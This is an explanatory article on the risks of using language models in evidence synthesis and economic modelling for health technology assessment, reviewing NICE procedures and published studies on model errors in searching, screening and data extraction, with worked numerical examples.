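# Risks of using language models to draft evidence syntheses for reimbursement decisions

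## How reimbursement decisions use evidence, and where language models enter

Health technology assessment (HTA) evaluates a drug, device or procedure to inform whether a health system should pay for it. In many countries, a public appraisal body, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), assesses the evidence and recommends or decides on reimbursement. Appraisal bodies seldom run their own trials. They rely on evidence synthesis, which means finding, selecting, appraising and combining the existing studies on a question, usually as a systematic review. They also use economic models to project the long-run costs and health effects of a treatment and its alternatives.

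Both kinds of work involve a lot of reading, copying numbers, programming and report writing. Since about 2023, people have begun to give parts of this work to language models, mainly to save time. Language models are AI systems trained on text that produce text or code in response to instructions. If a draft contains a wrong number or leaves out a trial, and nobody notices, the mistake reaches the committee that decides whether patients get the treatment.

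### From the question to the pooled result

In an invented example, a company has developed an injection for adults with moderate to severe ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and wants the National Health Service (NHS) to pay for it. NICE's appraisal manual (2022, last updated 31 March 2026) describes the steps. Other countries' procedures differ in detail.

NICE begins by defining the question in a document called the scope, which sets out the population, treatment, comparators and outcomes. For the colitis drug, the population might be adults whose disease has not responded to standard drugs, and the comparators would be the treatments the NHS already gives them. The outcomes would include remission, surgery, side effects and quality of life. NICE sends a draft to the company, clinicians and patient organisations for comment, normally for 28 days. If the scope left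 out a comparator, reviewers would have no reason to look for its trials, and every later step would change.

NICE then invites the company to take part. Under *Developing the guidance*, the process chapter of NICE's manual, the company has 56 calendar days from the invitation to send its submission, the package of evidence for the appraisal. The submission centres on a systematic review. The company's reviewers, who are often outside consultants, write a protocol that fixes the question and the rules for including studies before anyone sees the results. An information specialist turns the question into search strategies for databases such as Medline and Embase. A broad search can return thousands of records, most of them irrelevant.

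Two reviewers then screen the records by reading each title and abstract, discarding those that are clearly irrelevant, and reading the full text of the rest. NICE asks that more than one reviewer assess every record, and that the reviewers list the excluded studies with reasons and explain clearly how they settled disagreements. The reviewers extract data from each included study, such as who the patients were, what dose they received, and how many were in remission and when. They also rate the risk of bias, which is the chance that the way a trial was run distorted its result. They check how the investigators allocated patients to treatments, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, and how many patients dropped out.

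If several trials compare the injection with the same alternative, the reviewers can pool them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. They must also look into heterogeneity, meaning variation between trials beyond what chance would produce. Often, though, no trial compares the new drug with the treatment that the NHS actually uses. Suppose that both the injection and an older drug have trials against placebo. The reviewers can then make an adjusted indirect comparison:

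effect of new versus old = (effect of new versus placebo) − (effect of old versus placebo)

Suppose the new drug improves a symptom score by 6 points more than placebo and the old one by 4 points more, each with a standard error of 1.5. The new drug's estimated advantage is 2 points. The variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2.2 to 6.2. Each drug is clearly better than placebo, but the evidence is compatible with either drug being better than the other. The subtraction is also valid only if the two sets of trials are alike in whatever affects the size of the benefit, and specialists can reasonably disagree about whether they are. A network meta-analysis extends the same reasoning to many treatments at once. For all these methods, NICE requires analysts to preserve the randomisation within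 each trial, so they may not simply compare the treated patients of one trial with those of another.

### The economic model and the cost-effectiveness ratio

A trial of the injection might last a year, while patients live with the disease for decades. To cover the gap, health economists build a model with several health states, such as remission, active disease and life after surgery. They assign a cost and a quality of life to each state and project how long patients on each treatment will spend in it. NICE wants the projection to run long enough to include every important difference between the treatments, which often means a lifetime. The economists therefore have to assume how long the benefit lasts after the trial data end.

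The model expresses health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent. To calculate QALYs, economists multiply the time in each health state by its utility, a number that is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. Patients describe their health in a questionnaire, and members of the public supply the values for those states.

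Suppose that patients live ten years on either treatment, with an average utility of 0.75 on the injection and 0.70 on the older drug. The injection yields 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 QALYs and the older drug 7.0, a gain of 0.5. If the injection costs £14,000 more over the ten years, then:

cost-effectiveness ratio = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs = £14,000 ÷ 0.5 = £28,000 per QALY

A real model would also discount future costs and health effects by 3.5% a year. Even in this simple version, the ratio is sensitive to small errors. If the utility for the injection were entered as 0.74 instead of 0.75, the gain would fall to 0.4 QALYs and the ratio would rise by a quarter, to £35,000.

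### Critique, committee and threshold

The company sends its review, its report and a working copy of the model, with full access to the code. NICE also requires a senior medical officer of the company to sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the clinical trial data needed to address the scope. An external assessment group, which is an independent academic team, critiques the submission and does most of the validation, which NICE does not undertake to do itself. NICE and the group can send the company questions within 21 days of receiving the submission, and the company has 14 days to reply. The group then writes a report, often with its own changes to the model, and the company checks it for factual errors.

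When NICE appraises a single medicine, the external group normally starts from the company's review rather than doing a new one. People working for the company did the searching, screening and extraction, and any study they missed stays missing unless an assessor happens to know of it or repeats part of the search. When NICE appraises several medicines together, or evaluates devices, diagnostics and digital products, the external group does its own systematic reviews and modelling.

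The papers go to an independent committee, usually one to two weeks before it meets. For selected low-risk topics, NICE can arrange a decision outside a formal meeting. NICE gives the committee a range, currently £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, rather than a fixed ratio above which it must refuse. Below £25,000, the decision normally rests on the estimate itself. Within the range, the committee must say explicitly how it weighed the certainty of the ratio, benefits that the QALY leaves out, and effects on health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case must be increasingly strong. The colitis injection, at £28,000 per QALY, would fall inside the range.

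Committees also look at net health benefit, which is the health a treatment adds minus the health the same money could buy elsewhere in the NHS. For the injection, this is 0.5 − (£14,000 ÷ £25,000) = −0.06 QALYs at the lower value, a loss to the population's total health, and 0.5 − (£14,000 ÷ £35,000) = +0.1 QALYs at the higher value, a gain. If the committee recommends the injection, the NHS must fund it, normally within three months.

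The range is new, having been £20,000 to £30,000 for most of NICE's history. On 3 March 2026 the UK government (2026) laid regulations, in force from 24 March, that let ministers set the standard threshold. In the preceding consultation, *Changes to NICE regulations*, the Department of Health and Social Care argued that an elected government should set the threshold because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. NICE immediately applied the higher range to appraisals already under way, but it does not reopen past refusals. It uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 for treatments of ultra-rare diseases.

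The increase gives a rough idea of how many decisions fall close to the threshold. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects the extra £5,000 per QALY to let through three to five more medicines or indications annually. The industry's trade body, the ABPI, has published an early estimate of how many patients could benefit, reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026). An error of £5,000 per QALY would therefore leave most yes-or-no decisions unchanged but could reverse a few each year, affecting thousands of people. It could affect prices more often, since companies offer discounts to bring their cost-effectiveness ratios into the threshold range.

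NICE has also changed the quality-of-life part of the calculation, moving from a version of its preferred questionnaire, the EQ-5D, with three levels of answer to one with five. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the ABPI, Lamb (2026) warned that the new values could restrict access to some medicines, especially those that improve life without prolonging it. Anyone who drafts an economic model by following older submissions, with or without software, will find outdated figures for both parts of the calculation.

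### Why everyone wants to go faster

A systematic review takes about 67 weeks on average, according to an estimate that predates language models, and can cost more than $140,000. The company in the example has 56 days from its invitation to submit, so it has to start the review long before then. It can't finish early and wait, because appraisal bodies expect the searches to be no more than three to six months old at submission. Reviewers therefore repeat the search near the deadline, then screen any new studies and extract their data before the results can go into the economic model.

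European Union countries began jointly assessing the clinical evidence on some new medicines in January 2025, which has added to the workload. Each joint assessment has to serve many national health systems. Each country may want a different comparator or patient group, and each combination can require its own search criteria and analysis.

The appraisal bodies also have a backlog of reading, because they must examine a growing number of products and guidance goes out of date as new trials appear. Some hope to produce "living" assessments that they could update whenever evidence changes, but these would be hard to staff if each update took months of manual screening.

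### Older screening software and language models

Reviewers used machine learning well before chatbots existed. Programs such as ASReview and the ranking function in Rayyan learn from a reviewer's decisions on a first batch of records, then sort the rest so that those most likely to be relevant come first. The reviewer works down the list and stops either at the end or after a long enough run of irrelevant records. These programs rank or score records but cannot write a summary or fill in a table of results, and a person has to label records for each new review before they work.

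A language model needs no such training for each task. A reviewer can give it the inclusion criteria in plain English and ask whether a study meets them and why, then ask the same model to extract remission rates, write statistical code or draft the results section. This breadth makes it attractive and also widens the range of possible failures. A language model can wrongly reject a relevant trial, much as ranking software can put one at the bottom of its list, but it can also report a figure that the paper does not contain.

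The distinction matters when reading claims about how widely reviewers use "AI". Up to September 2025, 111 health-related reviews in the main databases had reported using some form of it. Of 134 uses, 88 were for screening titles and abstracts, and ASReview and Rayyan accounted for 42. Only eight reviews used OpenAI's generative models. Almost all the authors were academics, and only two articles came from collaborations with pharmaceutical companies, so the published literature gives little indication of how companies prepare submissions.

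### Companies and their consultants

The best evidence on where language models enter this process comes from people in the field. *Advancing the use of artificial intelligence in health technology assessment activities* (Trowman, Boysen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a forum that the professional society HTAi held in Portugal in January 2025. Half of the 94 delegates came from companies and half from public or non-profit organisations. Delegates said the most common uses of generative AI in health technology assessment (HTA) were writing search strings, screening abstracts, extracting data, running network meta-analyses, and building economic models or adapting them to another country. Companies were also beginning to use it to write and adapt their submissions.

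Those uses cover nearly every step that the colitis drug went through before its submission reached NICE. However, the account describes practice almost two years ago and gives no count of companies or submissions. In its delivery plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE states that industry has identified several uses in HTA and that "we believe" it is using them. NICE receives submissions every week but is still partly guessing about this. It does have rules on the matter, in a 2024 position statement.

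### Outside assessors

Little public information exists on how external assessment groups use language models. The models could, for example, help them rerun a company's search, extract the key trial results a second time for comparison, or explain the code of an unfamiliar economic model.

Assessment groups also face a confidentiality constraint that companies do not. NHS England negotiates confidential discounts on many medicines, and these affect the cost of the comparators in a model. NICE withholds the discounts on competitors' drugs from the company but gives them to the assessment group, which reruns the main analyses at the discounted prices in a confidential appendix. An assessor who pasted that appendix into a commercial chatbot would disclose those prices to an outside firm. To use a language model for this work, the group would need a system that keeps the data under its own control.

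### The appraisal bodies

Appraisal bodies vary widely in their use of generative AI. Trowman and colleagues found that some gave staff no access to it, while others were experimenting with existing tools or developing their own.

NICE's delivery plan has the most ambitious published target, which aims to halve the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030. During 2026/27 all staff are to receive generative AI tools and basic training, and the directorate that writes guidance on devices, diagnostics and digital products will be the first to build AI into its routine work. No company sends a full submission for those products, so assessors on the public side do the review, and any time saved or error introduced would be in their work.

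NICE runs two test environments for methods research. Its HTA Lab explores new approaches with outside parties, including the use of language models in economic modelling, and its AI Research Environment is a closed system for trying out tools. Work on literature reviewing is less advanced. This year NICE plans to draft an implementation plan for testing AI tools on scientific literature, and even that depends on copyright approval. Journal publishers own most of the articles that a reviewer would want to give a model, and a licence to read an article does not necessarily include permission to load it into software.

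*Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) describes how the institute runs an in-house experiment. Staff choose a model, tune it on part of the data and test it on the rest against measures fixed beforehand. They also compare the result with human performance and record the time saved. Sonabend-Friend, an associate director at NICE, also outlined possible futures for the HTA Lab to consider, including a system of AI agents that the institute would trust to complete an entire systematic review without human intervention, and a simulation of the committee. Neither is among the actions in the 2026/27 plan.

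Canada's experience has been less encouraging, at least for searching. *Evolving our Methods Through a Test and Learn Program* (2026), a conference presentation by search specialists at Canada's Drug Agency, describes how they listed 51 promising tools, scored them against standard criteria and tested three of the best against their usual methods. The tools had low sensitivity in database searches, meaning they missed too many relevant studies, but they helped a little with narrower jobs such as suggesting keywords. The agency now expects larger savings in grey literature, the reports and documents that appear outside journals, and is building its own tools to work through its existing checklists of sources. The list dates from late 2023 and only ten of its tools had a generative component, so the result is weak evidence about the best language models of 2026. The agency also could not determine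 the data sources of several products on the list, and some products required users to upload full articles in breach of licence agreements.

The widest survey is *Global Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Health Technology Assessment*, by Ting, Badin and colleagues, who work for AstraZeneca and a research consultancy. They searched the publications of agencies in 17 countries up to October 2025 and found 37 relevant documents from nine agencies. The bodies with some form of guidance included IQWiG in Germany, the Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS) in France and FIMEA in Finland. Belgium's KCE and Norway's NIPH had run pilots on screening abstracts, synthesising evidence and modelling. European pilots often required a tool to find more than 95% of the relevant studies. The survey counts older machine learning and generative AI together, so it does not show how many of these pilots involved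 a language model.

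## Errors in finding, selecting and extracting studies

Many of the European pilots required a tool to find 95% of the relevant studies, but a tool that does so still misses one in twenty. A drafted evidence synthesis can also contain a number that no trial reported, or a real number in the wrong place. Some of these mistakes are much easier to notice than others.

### Kinds of error

| Error | Definition | Example from the colitis review |
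|---|---|---|
| Omission | A relevant study or value exists, but the draft lacks it | The search misses a trial; the data table has no remission rate at week 52 |
| Fabrication | The draft contains a study or value that exists in no source | A reference to a trial that nobody ran; a dropout count for a trial that reported none |
| Misattribution | A genuine value sits under the wrong arm, time point, subgroup, outcome or analysis | The placebo group's remission rate appears as the injection's |
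| Unit or statistic mix-up | The digits are right, but the label is wrong | A standard error entered as a standard deviation, or a median as a mean |
| Misread table or figure | The reader or software mistakes the layout or scale | A value from the next column; a wrong point on a survival curve |

The last category overlaps with the others, since a slip of one column usually yields a value from the wrong arm.

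Researchers classify errors differently, which makes published rates hard to compare. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, counted a value from the wrong arm, outcome or time point as "incorrect" and kept "fabricated" for values the model made up. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, used "hallucinated" for both, so their hallucinations include real numbers in the wrong place. Oami and colleagues also graded severity. In outcome data, they called an error major if it could change the result of a meta-analysis, such as a wrong number of randomised patients or events, and minor if it probably would not, such as a rounding error.

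An invented trial is fairly easy to catch because its reference does not lead to a real article. A misattributed number is harder to catch, because someone who searches the article for it will find it and may accept it without reading the column heading. Mix-ups of units and statistics often produce implausible values, which stand out when all the trials are side by side. An omitted value leaves a blank if the form has a box for it, but nothing in the draft shows that a study was omitted.

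### How errors get into a draft

In a typical pipeline, a language model drafts the search string, software runs it in the databases, and a model screens each record against the inclusion criteria. A parser then converts the articles from PDF to text, the model extracts the data items listed in a prompt, and a script copies the answers into a spreadsheet.

Errors in a search string written by a model mainly cause the search to miss studies. If the model leaves out an old code name for the injection, the search can miss every trial that used only that name. Fabricated studies tend to come from asking a chatbot to name the relevant studies without connecting it to a database. The chatbot then writes plausible references, some of which match no real paper.

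Parsing can cause errors because a PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not which table row and column it belongs to. If the parser drops a heading that spans two columns, the model receives two remission rates with nothing to show which is for week 8 and which is for week 52. If it drops a footnote that says the brackets contain standard errors, the model may extract them as standard deviations. Parsers also fail outright. In a test on 290 insomnia trials, one parser could not extract proper text from eight because the files had too many pages.

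Vague prompts can also cause errors. A request for "the remission rate" with no time point leaves the model to choose one, though the protocol should have specified it. The output format can cause errors too, because a compulsory box for the standard deviation makes the model more likely to supply one even when the article gives only a confidence interval. Some models don't follow the format. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by asking for a plain yes or no on whether to include each full article. Some of the smaller models gave a usable answer only about 40% of the time.

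### Searching

Models have performed worst at searching, although the evidence is very limited. Up to January 2025, three comparisons of generative AI tools with human searchers had been published. The tools found between 4% and 32% of the relevant studies, 13% on average. With the worst AI search, a reviewer would have had to read 1,287 records for each relevant one, compared with at most 35 for the human searches. In the one comparison that timed the work, the tools took 5 to 57 minutes and the people took 644.

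Rashid, Yi and colleagues, in *Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Assisting Systematic Review Process*, reviewed 30 experiments published up to March 2025 and advised against using generative AI for literature searches. Canada's Drug Agency also found low sensitivity when it tested search tools. These products are all old now, and newer ones may well search better, but recent experiments tend to start after the search. Zabaleta and Lin, for example, began with records from a search a librarian had refined. Sensitivity in such a study is measured only on the records that the search had already found.

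### Screening

In seven comparisons up to January 2025, models misjudged between 8% and 71% of titles and abstracts, with a median of 34%. These rates combine records that the models wrongly kept, which take a reviewer a few minutes each at the next stage, with records that they wrongly discarded, which drop out of the review.

Much of the variation comes from how people prompt the models. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on Llama and Mistral models, using four reviews published after the models' training data ended so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Sensitivity averaged 84%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Results for other open models are also mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), LLaMA 3.3 found 67.5% of the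 eligible records in a hand-labelled sample and LLaMA 4 Scout found 80%.

A cautious set-up can raise sensitivity but leaves people more records to read. In a review of drugs for a rare bone disease, *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* (2026), the researchers told GPT-4o to keep every record marked "yes" or "maybe". It kept all 13 studies that people finally selected, along with 96 that it should have dropped, but 13 is a small number from which to judge sensitivity. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) covers five reviews, one of them a review of economic evaluations, which companies also need for a submission. At the title and abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, and Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%.

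The best recent comparison of language models with human screeners is *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), which used a review of research on how people interpret each other's gaze. A lead reviewer screened 1,131 titles and abstracts, four trained student assistants divided the same records between them, and seven runs of various language models each screened the full set. The researchers read 859 articles in full and judged 316 eligible.

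None of the reviewers or models did well alone. The lead reviewer, the student team and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82% to 83% of the eligible studies and kept 42% to 45% of all records. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57%. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the whole list at once instead of in smaller files, it found only about two thirds of the eligible studies. They did not test batch size in isolation, so other factors may explain part of the drop. The true share of eligible studies found is probably lower in every case, because the researchers read only articles that at least one of four screening workflows had kept, so they did not count eligible studies that all four had missed.

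The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same prompt and files and had almost identical overall scores, but they gave different decisions on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that one run kept and the other discarded. A company that reported only its tool's sensitivity would not reveal this variation, and an assessor who repeated the screening could arrive at a different set of trials.

Whether two screeners miss the same records matters even more. If each missed about 17% of the 316 eligible records and their mistakes were unrelated, they would miss about ten of the same records. The pairs in the experiment compare with that figure as follows.

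| Pair of independent screeners | Eligible records that both missed | Records that at least one kept |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and student team | 6 | 647 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 9 | 648 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 20 | 648 |
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of GPT-5.4 | 40 | 548 |

Two people found 98% of the eligible studies. Two runs of the same model found 87%, because the second run mostly repeated the first one's mistakes. Running a model twice is therefore a poor substitute for a second reviewer, although a model working alongside the lead reviewer did nearly as well as the two human workflows. Studies on this subject were unusually hard to screen, since a paper can mention gaze without studying its social meaning. Criteria such as "adults with ulcerative colitis in a randomised trial" should be easier for everyone to apply.

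Zabaleta and Lin report a much better result. They combined the votes of several models and kept a record if enough of them favoured it. On a hand-labelled test set, this found every relevant paper and cut the reading by about 90%. But the test set was only part of a hand-labelled sample of 2,000 records, and the whole sample contained only 52 relevant papers. The researchers then applied the combination to nearly 41,000 unlabelled records. It led them to 1,767 more relevant papers and discarded 36,816 records. When they checked a random 500 of the discarded records, they found two relevant ones.

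Two relevant papers in 500 discarded records is an error rate of 0.4%, which would mean about 147 relevant papers were missed among all 36,816. On that estimate, the combination found 1,767 of 1,914 relevant papers, or 92%. Because the estimate rests on only two papers, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 99%. In any review where relevant studies are rare, a tiny error rate among discarded records can mean missing a large share of the evidence.

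### One missing trial among forty

Suppose 40 studies are relevant to the question about the colitis injection, and a model screens with 95% sensitivity. On average, it will miss two of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Losses add up across steps. If the search, abstract screening and full-text reading each have a sensitivity of 95%, overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, and the review loses almost six of 40 eligible studies.

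Missing studies often do little harm. If they are two of 30 placebo-controlled trials with similar results, the pooled estimate hardly moves. They matter more if one of them is the only head-to-head trial comparing the injection with the older drug. The reviewers then have to rely on the indirect comparison through placebo, which gave the injection an advantage of 2 points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 6.2).

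Now suppose that the missing trial found an advantage of 4 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The indirect estimate has a variance of 4.5 and the direct one a variance of 2.25. If the two agree well enough to combine, each counts in proportion to one over its variance:

combined advantage = (2 ÷ 4.5 + 4 ÷ 2.25) ÷ (1 ÷ 4.5 + 1 ÷ 2.25) = 3.3 points

With the missing trial included, the confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 5.7, which favours the injection. Without it, the committee can't tell which drug is better. Omitting a trial can equally make the product look better than it is. If the missing trial had found the older drug better by 1 point, including it would have made the combined advantage exactly zero.

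If every study were equally likely to be missed, the head-to-head trial would have a 5% chance of being missed. The results from Figalová and colleagues suggest that some studies are more likely to be missed than others, since GPT-5.4 missed the same 40 eligible studies in both runs. If the head-to-head trial has an uninformative abstract, its chance of being missed is higher than 5%, and a second run may not find it.

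### Extracting data

Language models make every kind of error in the first table above when they extract data. In five comparisons with people up to January 2025, they got between 4% and 31% of data items wrong, and did worse on outcomes and descriptions of treatments than on publication years or participant numbers. Rashid and colleagues judged generative AI effective for data extraction, even for complex information, but the more detailed experiments support a less favourable view, at least for the outcome data that a meta-analysis needs.

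Li and colleagues extracted data by hand from the 58 randomised trials behind six published meta-analyses in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics, and compared it with the output of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3. With a general prompt, 86% to 94% of the statistical results the models returned were correct, but the models returned only 21% to 45% of the results they should have found.

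A topic-specific prompt that named the outcomes to look for raised Gemini's share to 76%, with 95% of its answers still correct. Asking the models to review their own answers added less than two percentage points on average. Across all models and methods, the researchers counted about 22,000 errors. Missing items made up 87.8%, wrong values 10.3%, answers that were too vague 1.2% and wrong units 0.7%. The wrong values included misattributions that would look reasonable in a table, such as a control group of 32 patients that should have been 17, and the percentage of men in the whole trial instead of the percentage in the treated group.

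Oami and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested models from 2024 on 36 studies of sepsis treatment. Claude 3 Sonnet extracted 81% of outcome items without error, GPT-4o 64% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 28%. All three did better on background facts such as study design and patient characteristics, at 82% to 92%. Fabricated values made up 4% to 10% of the errors in outcome data, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the extraction weeks later, the models gave consistent outcome data only 45% to 66% of the time. Results were broadly similar for free and paywalled articles, which is evidence against the models reproducing papers from their training data.

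Performance has improved since then, but it depends heavily on the material. An automated system extracted 60% of numerical items correctly from five new insomnia trials when it used GPT-4o, and 74% when it used OpenAI's later model o3. The GPT-4o version reached 96% on ten psoriasis trials that had few missing items, when set to extract four items at a time. Extraction accuracy in one review is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in the next.

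The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) gave both models the same eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients and asked them to extract 48 items from each study, 384 in all. Both models were fully correct on the same 315 items (82%), and each model individually was correct on 85%. Each model took about half an hour, and the total cost was little more than $3.

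The paper's table does not support another claim in the abstract, that at least one model was fully correct on 95% of items. The categories in which one or both models were correct add up to 339 items, or 88%, which leaves 45 items on which neither was fully correct. In 43 of those 45 cases, the models were either both wrong or both incomplete, and the incomplete answers nearly always matched. A reviewer who relied on disagreement between the models to flag errors would have missed most of them.

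Accepting only answers on which two models agree removes most fabrications, because two models seldom invent the same number. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites an experiment with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both now old, in which about 2.5% of a single model's answers were fabricated, compared with 0.25% of the answers on which the two models agreed. Agreement is less useful for detecting omissions, since both models can easily overlook the same footnote.

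Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, examined why values end up in the wrong place. They asked GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL to extract increasingly complex records from 52 papers in five fields. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model invents or omits items. Scores were around 0.7 for single facts, such as the country or the sample size. Both models scored zero on complete records, which consisted of the two variables, the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size.

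The researchers used a parser that preserved tables and headings, so poor text conversion is unlikely to be the main reason for the errors. The models usually recognised the components but combined them wrongly. Among the wrong answers to questions about pairs of variables, 15.5% swapped cause and outcome. In the questions that also asked for the method or effect, 21.6% of the wrong answers gave a real pair but matched it to the wrong analysis. This happened most in papers that used the same variables in several tables, as trial reports commonly do when they present results for all patients, for those who completed treatment and for subgroups.

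The scoring was strict, a single expert made the answer key, and the models had no tools. The papers covered statistical associations rather than treatment trials. A well-built commercial pipeline should do better than zero on the colitis trials. But the pattern fits the misplaced subgroup values that Li and colleagues saw in randomised trials, and it also appears in newer models.

Figures calculated across studies are especially prone to error. Tan and D'Souza asked the models to count the studies with more than 100 participants and to calculate the average sample size. The count was right in only 20% of cases, although the sample sizes behind it were fairly accurate. An average can be badly wrong if one large study is left out. The nine medical papers have 1,391,776 participants in total, of whom 1,323,052 are in one study. Leaving out that study reduces the average from about 155,000 to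 about 8,600.

Data for economic models may be even harder to extract. In a review of the cost of advanced pancreatic cancer, a language model inside a commercial review platform extracted 73% of items correctly on average. For costs, 25% of its answers were wrong, possibly because studies report costs in many different ways. The language model invented nothing, since it worked only from the articles the reviewers had uploaded, but many of the costs it extracted would have been unsuitable for an economic model.

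### A standard error in the wrong box

Mix-ups of statistics, such as recording a standard error as a standard deviation, are rare in counts of extraction errors, but a single one can dominate a meta-analysis. The standard deviation describes how much individual patients vary. The standard error describes how precisely the trial measured the average, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. Articles often print either one after a ± sign, sometimes identifying it only in a footnote.

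Take a trial with 100 patients per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points in each arm. The standard error of each average is 20 ÷ √100 = 2. A fixed-effect meta-analysis, which assumes that all trials estimate the same true effect, weights each trial by one over the variance of its result:

correct variance of the difference = 20² ÷ 100 + 20² ÷ 100 = 8, so the weight is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125

If the model enters the 2 as the standard deviation, the calculation becomes:

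wrong variance = 2² ÷ 100 + 2² ÷ 100 = 0.08, so the weight is 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5

The trial gets 100 times the weight it should. This factor always equals the number of patients per arm, so the error is worst in large trials.

Suppose this is one of ten trials of the same size, and it found a benefit of 6 points while each of the others found 3. With the correct figure, it has 10% of the weight, and the pooled benefit is 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1). With the error, it has 92% of the weight, and the pooled benefit rises to 5.8 points (5.2 to 6.3), so the wrong estimate also appears much more precise.

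Reviewers often choose a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true effect to vary between trials and spreads the weight more evenly. With these numbers, however, the common DerSimonian–Laird random-effects method still gives the faulty trial about 81% of the weight. Anyone who looks at the plot of all ten trials should notice that one confidence interval is a tenth as wide as the others. The opposite mistake, entering a standard deviation as a standard error, is harder to spot because it leaves the trial with almost no weight.

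### How often people get it wrong

People make the same kinds of errors, so a fair assessment of a model has to compare it with them. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a methodological review in which a single person extracting data typically made errors in 15% to more than 40% of cases. A second, independent extractor reduces the errors but does not remove them.

Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, measured human reviewers' accuracy on two simple tasks using 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. A single reviewer correctly classified the treatment as a drug or something else 89% of the time and gave the right number of randomised patients 95% of the time. Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, reached 96% and 98%. Even this standard procedure recorded the wrong number of patients for about one abstract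 in 60.

To look for remaining human errors, the researchers ran eight small language models and rechecked the abstracts in which at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the human one. For the number of patients, there were 45 such cases, and the models were right in 18. The person who settled these cases could see the models' explanations, which may have influenced some decisions. Nobody rechecked the abstracts in which people and models agreed, so any mistakes they shared were not counted.

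This makes accuracy figures for models harder to interpret, because researchers nearly always score models against human answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), which tested extraction on a review of 536 simulation studies, warns that treating human labels as perfect may overstate the models' errors. Some disagreements come from different readings of a criterion rather than an error by either side. When the *Core open science practices* team rechecked a set of their own labels on data sharing, they changed about a third, mostly for this reason.

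### The claim that models already do better

The strongest evidence for automation comes from otto-SR, a language-model workflow from the University of Toronto that screens articles, extracts data and rates the risk of bias. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, its developers compare it with graduate-level researchers. In screening 32,357 citations from five reviews, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for the researchers, and was almost equally good at discarding irrelevant records. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the researchers.

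The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, whose systematic reviews many appraisal bodies treat as a benchmark. It processed 146,276 citations and found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had included 64. In most of the reviews, it wrongly excluded no studies. In the new analyses, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and those of a third stopped being significant. Cao presented the work at a conference of health economists in May 2026, called its performance "superhuman" and said that two days of computing had replaced about 12 work-years.

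The human figures are believable, since the sensitivity of 81.7% is very close to what Figalová and colleagues measured for people working alone. But Cao says the comparison was with the traditional dual workflow, and in the gaze review two human workflows together reached a sensitivity of 98%. The difference may come from the subject, the reviewers' experience or how the two teams combined their reviewers' decisions. An appraisal body would need to know which, because a submission normally relies on two reviewers.

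The Cochrane results need similar care. The team updated the reviews as well as repeating them, so some of the 50 extra studies may be trials published after the originals. Two people also checked every discrepancy, and the revised meta-analyses used the output they had verified, so the three changed conclusions did not come from the model alone. If the Cochrane reviewers did overlook many trials, the decisions of earlier reviewers, which were treated as the correct answers in the screening test, are doubtful too.

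Independent groups could settle much of this by running otto-SR on their own reviews, but the developers had not released it to the public as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page.

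## Errors in economic models built with language models

The economic model is built after the review, and language models can now write most of its code from a plain-English description. As of October 2025, NICE had not knowingly received a company model built this way, but it expected to. *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) describes three experiments that NICE's HTA Lab ran to prepare.

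### How people build an economic model

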